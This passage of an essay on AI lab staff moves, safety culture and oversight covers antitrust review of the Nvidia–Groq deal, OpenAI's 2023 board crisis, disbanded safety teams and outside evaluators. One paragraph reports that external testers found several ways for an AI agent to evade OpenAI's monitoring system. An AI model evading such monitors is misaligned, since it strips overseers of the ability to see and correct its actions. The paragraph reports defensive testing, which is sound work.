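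The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq, the largest of these deals, to avoid review. It opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced their agreement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers.

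The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that antitrust law generally asks whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. But it adds that Groq can continue to exist, with its engineers free to work anywhere, and still not compete as it did. Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild around the people who stayed. The deal will look more like ordinary hiring if Groq becomes a serious competitor again. If Groq fades despite keeping its technology, regulators will have a good example of a firm whose capability left with its staff, though this would be evidence about chips rather than AI models.

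If a team counted as an asset, regulators could review a deal to hire it, but they would still have to show harm to competition. That depends on how easily others could assemble an equally good team. Regulators cleared the hiring of Inflection's team because the company was a weak competitor. Nvidia dominates the market for training chips, so a similar finding would be harder to reach for Groq's team.

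Merger review has one clear advantage over noncompetes because it binds the buyer instead of the researcher. It can still delay researchers, since American companies must usually wait at least 30 days after notifying regulators, and a full investigation can take most of a year. A team that can't move during the review is in much the same position as one under a noncompete, except that all its members become free on the same day.

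Regulators could avoid the delay by acting after the hiring, but they would have few remedies. They can fine the buyer or cancel its licence, but they can't order engineers back to their old jobs, so they can restore less of a startup's capability when more of it depends on the team. According to The Next Web, the Justice Department is unlikely to force Nvidia to unwind the deal.

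## What the answer means for safety culture

A team that changes employers takes its know-how and its habits about risk with it. Its members may be used to pausing a training run when a test result looks odd, or to carrying on and writing up the problem later. People who study dangerous industries call such shared habits and priorities safety culture. If these habits belong to the team, a lab could lose them as suddenly as it could lose the skill to train a model.

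### Attitudes and framework

A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. People used it for five years without agreeing on what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and give each problem the attention it deserves.

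In this account, managers supply one part of safety culture, a framework of written policy, clear responsibilities, money, and reviews by people outside the normal chain of command. Staff supply the other part, attitudes such as asking what could go wrong before starting a task and stopping to think when something unexpected happens. The framework stays with the firm when people leave, but their attitudes go with them. The experts thought that good procedures were not enough if staff followed them mechanically. A lab could therefore keep every safety document and still become less safe if its most careful people left.

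Attitudes are hard to inspect, and the IAEA's experts expected every organisation to say it already followed their advice. The IAEA therefore lists visible signs, such as whether bonuses depend on output alone and how managers react when a safety problem delays restarting a plant. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is how the lab responds when testers ask for another month before a launch. The list is expert advice rather than a research finding, and reactor operators know much better than AI labs what an accident would look like.

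Norms can travel with a team because they rest partly on what colleagues expect of one another. A researcher is more likely to report a worrying result if the last person who did so was thanked rather than punished. Someone who moves to a new lab alone has to find out how colleagues there treat such reports, but a group that moves together already knows how its own members treat them, though not how its new investors and managers will react.

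### What closeness does to a norm

In *Group Cohesiveness in the Industrial Work Group*, Seashore (1954) surveyed 5,871 workers in 228 groups at a machinery factory. Members of cohesive groups produced at more similar rates than members of looser ones. Cohesive groups also differed more from the factory's average, and whether they were above or below it depended on whether members felt that the company supported them.

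If Seashore's finding about output also applies to safety, members of a close team will have similar attitudes to risk, but those attitudes could be careless. The evidence is indirect, because Seashore measured output rather than safety, and it doesn't establish causes. The pattern also did not hold up when he replaced actual output with the rate workers considered reasonable. He found that groups were closer when they were small and had been together longer, and the core of a spinout usually meets both conditions.

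Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied a different quality, the shared belief that a team will not embarrass or punish someone for speaking up. She distinguished it from cohesion because close groups can be less willing to disagree. In an earlier study of hospitals, a nurse on one team said the drugs were so toxic that nobody was afraid to tell the manager about a mistake. A nurse on another team in the same hospital said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial".

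In the main study, 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture maker answered a questionnaire, and managers who used each team's work rated the team separately. Psychological safety explained 63 percent of the differences between teams in how much their members said they asked for help, sought feedback and discussed errors. It explained 35 percent when the outside managers rated these behaviours. The first figure is probably inflated, because the same people rated both psychological safety and the behaviours. The managers also gave higher performance ratings to teams that did more of these things.

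In Edmondson's study of one furniture company, about 39 percent of the variation in members' answers about psychological safety lay between teams, which supports the idea that such norms belong largely to teams. Once Edmondson accounted for the leader's coaching and the company's support, how long members had been on the team made no detectable difference. Years of shared work may build team-specific skill without making anyone readier to admit a mistake, so a team that moves without its leader might keep much of its skill but lose this norm. However, furniture makers rarely face a catastrophe, and the study covered one firm at one point in time.

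In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink, in which members of a close group care so much about agreeing that they stop questioning their plans. He based it on American policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which he compared with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

Later tests gave little support to the claim that close groups are more prone to groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies, and in three of them members of close groups held back their doubts less than members of looser groups. It also cites a meta-analysis of nine experiments that found no overall link between cohesion and decision quality, though the data hinted at worse decisions in large groups whose members were close because they liked one another rather than because they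 cared about the task. A piece in *The Psychologist* put it more bluntly, concluding that there was no empirical support for groupthink as a product of highly cohesive groups.

Leadership had a more consistent effect. In one experiment, groups whose leader announced a preferred solution early tended to adopt it, even though members privately agreed with it less. The experiments can't rule out Janis's idea, because students grouped for an afternoon are very different from colleagues who resigned from a company together. But combined with Edmondson's results, they suggest that how a lab's leaders respond to bad news matters more than how close its staff are.

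### Anthropic's founders and the lab they left

The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and the company's direction. The founders shared an attitude to risk from the start, and they built parts of it into Anthropic's structure and policies. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and created a trust with the power to choose some of its board members. In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them.

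OpenAI lost Dario Amodei, its head of research, who had earlier led its safety team, along with Daniela Amodei, its vice president for safety and policy, and Jack Clark, its policy director. It quickly filled part of the gap by hiring Jan Leike from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. His team helped develop the training method later used for ChatGPT. It is less clear that OpenAI replaced the influence of the people who left, since a new team leader has less standing with a chief executive than a head of research does.

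People who care most about safety may also gather in one place. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire calculated that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. Many probably moved for reasons other than safety, including the rising value of Anthropic's shares. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose two labs each have 100 staff, 30 of whom would object to a rushed release. If 15 objectors move from one lab to the other, objectors fall to 18 percent of staff at the first lab (15 of 85) and rise to 39 percent at the second (45 of 115).

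When objectors leave one lab for another, the number of objectors in the industry stays the same. The move makes an accident more likely if the least careful lab is the one that causes it, but could make one less likely if other labs copy the most careful lab. There has been some copying, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's. But Anthropic's founders also created another strong competitor, which puts every lab under more pressure to release quickly.

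### The crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board controlled the company through a nonprofit, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four directors, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced a new AI research team under Altman. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to join it unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by that afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 staff, or 97 percent, had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

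Altman returned five days after his dismissal (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*), and three of the four directors who had fired him resigned (Courthouse News).

The staff's threat to leave worked because the board controlled the firm but not where they worked. Noncompetes could not hold them in California, and Microsoft had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Mass departures are usually hard because nobody wants to resign first, and Microsoft's job offer solved that problem. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept a well-known company with hardly anyone to run it.

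OpenAI's staff argued that the board was unfit to oversee the company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), they alleged in their letter that the remaining executives had asked the directors to make way for a qualified board, and that the directors had replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, wrote that this was "not a civil war" and that everyone at OpenAI was united.

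The directors who fired Sam Altman gave their side under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. Helen Toner blamed a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Tasha McCauley testified that the board doubted it could trust what he told it, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. According to Piedmont Exedra, she had also heard that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". On her account, a board can't supervise a chief executive who controls what it hears and can call on the staff against it. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's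 *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports, but it was judging Musk's claims, not the firing.

The 97 percent is poor evidence that the staff shared a view of Altman or of safety. Sutskever signed the letter even though he had compiled a 52-page document against Altman (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He later explained that he wanted to save the company from destruction. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed. She has since testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

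Money also pushed people to sign the letter. Investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion but had not yet paid, Fortune (2023) reported. Fortune's writer also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Once 500 colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would stand out. The number of signatures shows that nearly everyone wanted the company to survive, which is enough to overrule a board, but it is little evidence of anyone's safety norms.

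### Safety teams that OpenAI dissolved

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic within two weeks, and several members of his team followed.

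| Team | Ended | Its work | Where its people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Controlling AI smarter than people | Sutskever to Safe Superintelligence, Leike and others to Anthropic, the rest to other OpenAI groups |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Judging whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI | Its leader, Miles Brundage, to independent policy work, others to OpenAI jobs or out of the company |
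| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Six or seven people to other OpenAI jobs, with its leader, Joshua Achiam, becoming chief futurist |

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 that the company had offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs there. She saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. Piedmont Exedra also reports that she worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of staff working on long-term AI risks had fallen from about 30 to 16.

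OpenAI's defence was that safety work belongs inside the teams that build models. IAEA guidance partly supports this, since the agency wants everyone involved to feel responsible. But the agency also advises large organisations to keep independent internal units that oversee safety and report to senior management. Superalignment was not quite such a unit either, because it did research and had no power to stop a release. OpenAI has kept other parts of a framework, including a safety committee chaired by a board member, Zico Kolter.

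The three endings were also quite different. The Mission Alignment team was small, did little technical work and seems to have lost nobody at first. The end of Superalignment is the clearer case of norms leaving with people, because Leike criticised the company's priorities as he left and several colleagues followed him to a competitor, though the field kept their skills.

Leike's complaint about computing power also shows why a committed team may not be enough. A team can bring its own attitudes to a lab, but it needs the firm's chips to act on them. Safety research competes with product work for those chips, and the firm decides who gets them.

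### Hiring people who believe in the mission

A lab that wants to keep its norms as it grows can hire people who already share them. According to Axios, Dario Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money instead of the mission, a reasonable concern at a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

Suppose that everyone at a lab holds a norm, that the staff triples each year and that nobody leaves. Each newcomer picks the norm up with a probability of *q* times the share of existing staff who hold it. Each year that share is then multiplied by

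*(1 + 2q) / 3*

After five years, 71 percent of the staff still hold the norm if *q* is 0.9, but only 21 percent do if *q* is 0.6. Hiring people who care about the mission can raise *q*, and small improvements add up quickly. The IAEA also recommends considering people's attitudes to safety when hiring and promoting them. Staff who believe in the mission are also harder for competitors to hire away, and may accept a delay that lowers the value of their shares.

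The Brookings commentary takes the opposing view, urging researchers to resist hiring only "true believers", who will be less critical. It argues that lab staff are the public's first line of defence, since they have pushed back against military contracts and demanded protection for whistleblowers. If so, a lab that hires for agreement weakens that defence.

People who believe in a safety mission can also use it to justify the race it was meant to restrain. Anthropic has publicly argued that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have careful labs at the frontier. Someone who accepts this can treat almost any acceleration as a contribution to safety, because falling behind would leave the frontier to careless competitors. Every lab that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument, but they can't all be right about being more careful.

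In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued. The company committed instead to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports. Defenders of the change can argue that a pause by one lab would not have made the world safer and that an honest policy should admit this, while critics can argue that a promise dropped under competitive pressure was never much of a restraint. The founders were still in charge when the policy changed, so a lab's priorities can shift without a team leaving.

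That month Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly about how hard it was to let values govern actions. One resignation can't show whether the company usually considers internal dissent. A record of the objections staff raised before each release, and how often they changed the outcome, would be better evidence, but no lab publishes one.

Hiring people who believe in its mission probably protects a lab's priorities against temptations that affect people individually, such as a large offer from a competitor. It gives little protection against a mistake that everyone at the lab shares, because the lab chose not to hire the people best placed to notice it.

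### Checks that don't depend on the team

In June 2026, Mira Murati argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks (Dina 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). Such checks have to work even when a lab's staff agree with one another and with their leaders.

Whistleblower law can work even if only one person disagrees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

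California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, fills some of that gap. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, even if nothing illegal has happened. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer on a pretraining team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on older, narrower laws.

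Outside evaluators can look for problems without waiting for an insider to come forward. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit that studied its research speed, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

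In an earlier exercise with such access, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models. Its own staff could have found the same gap, but people who build a system tend to share the assumptions behind it.

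AI evaluators have a weaker position than bank examiners. Examiners have a legal right to work inside banks, whereas evaluators can stay only as long as their agreement with the lab lasts. Even legal power doesn't guarantee independence. A 2009 review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they worked inside. Evaluators who spend every day with a lab's researchers could absorb the norms they are there to check, and the labs can also hire them. Rotating evaluators between labs would reduce the first problem, and a waiting period before they could join a lab would reduce the second.

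Safety checks such as outside evaluations and reporting channels apply to labs, so they don't carry over when a team moves. If a group leaves Anthropic for a startup, METR's evaluations of Anthropic won't cover its new work. California requires an anonymous channel for reporting dangers only at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a new lab may have experienced researchers but no such channel.
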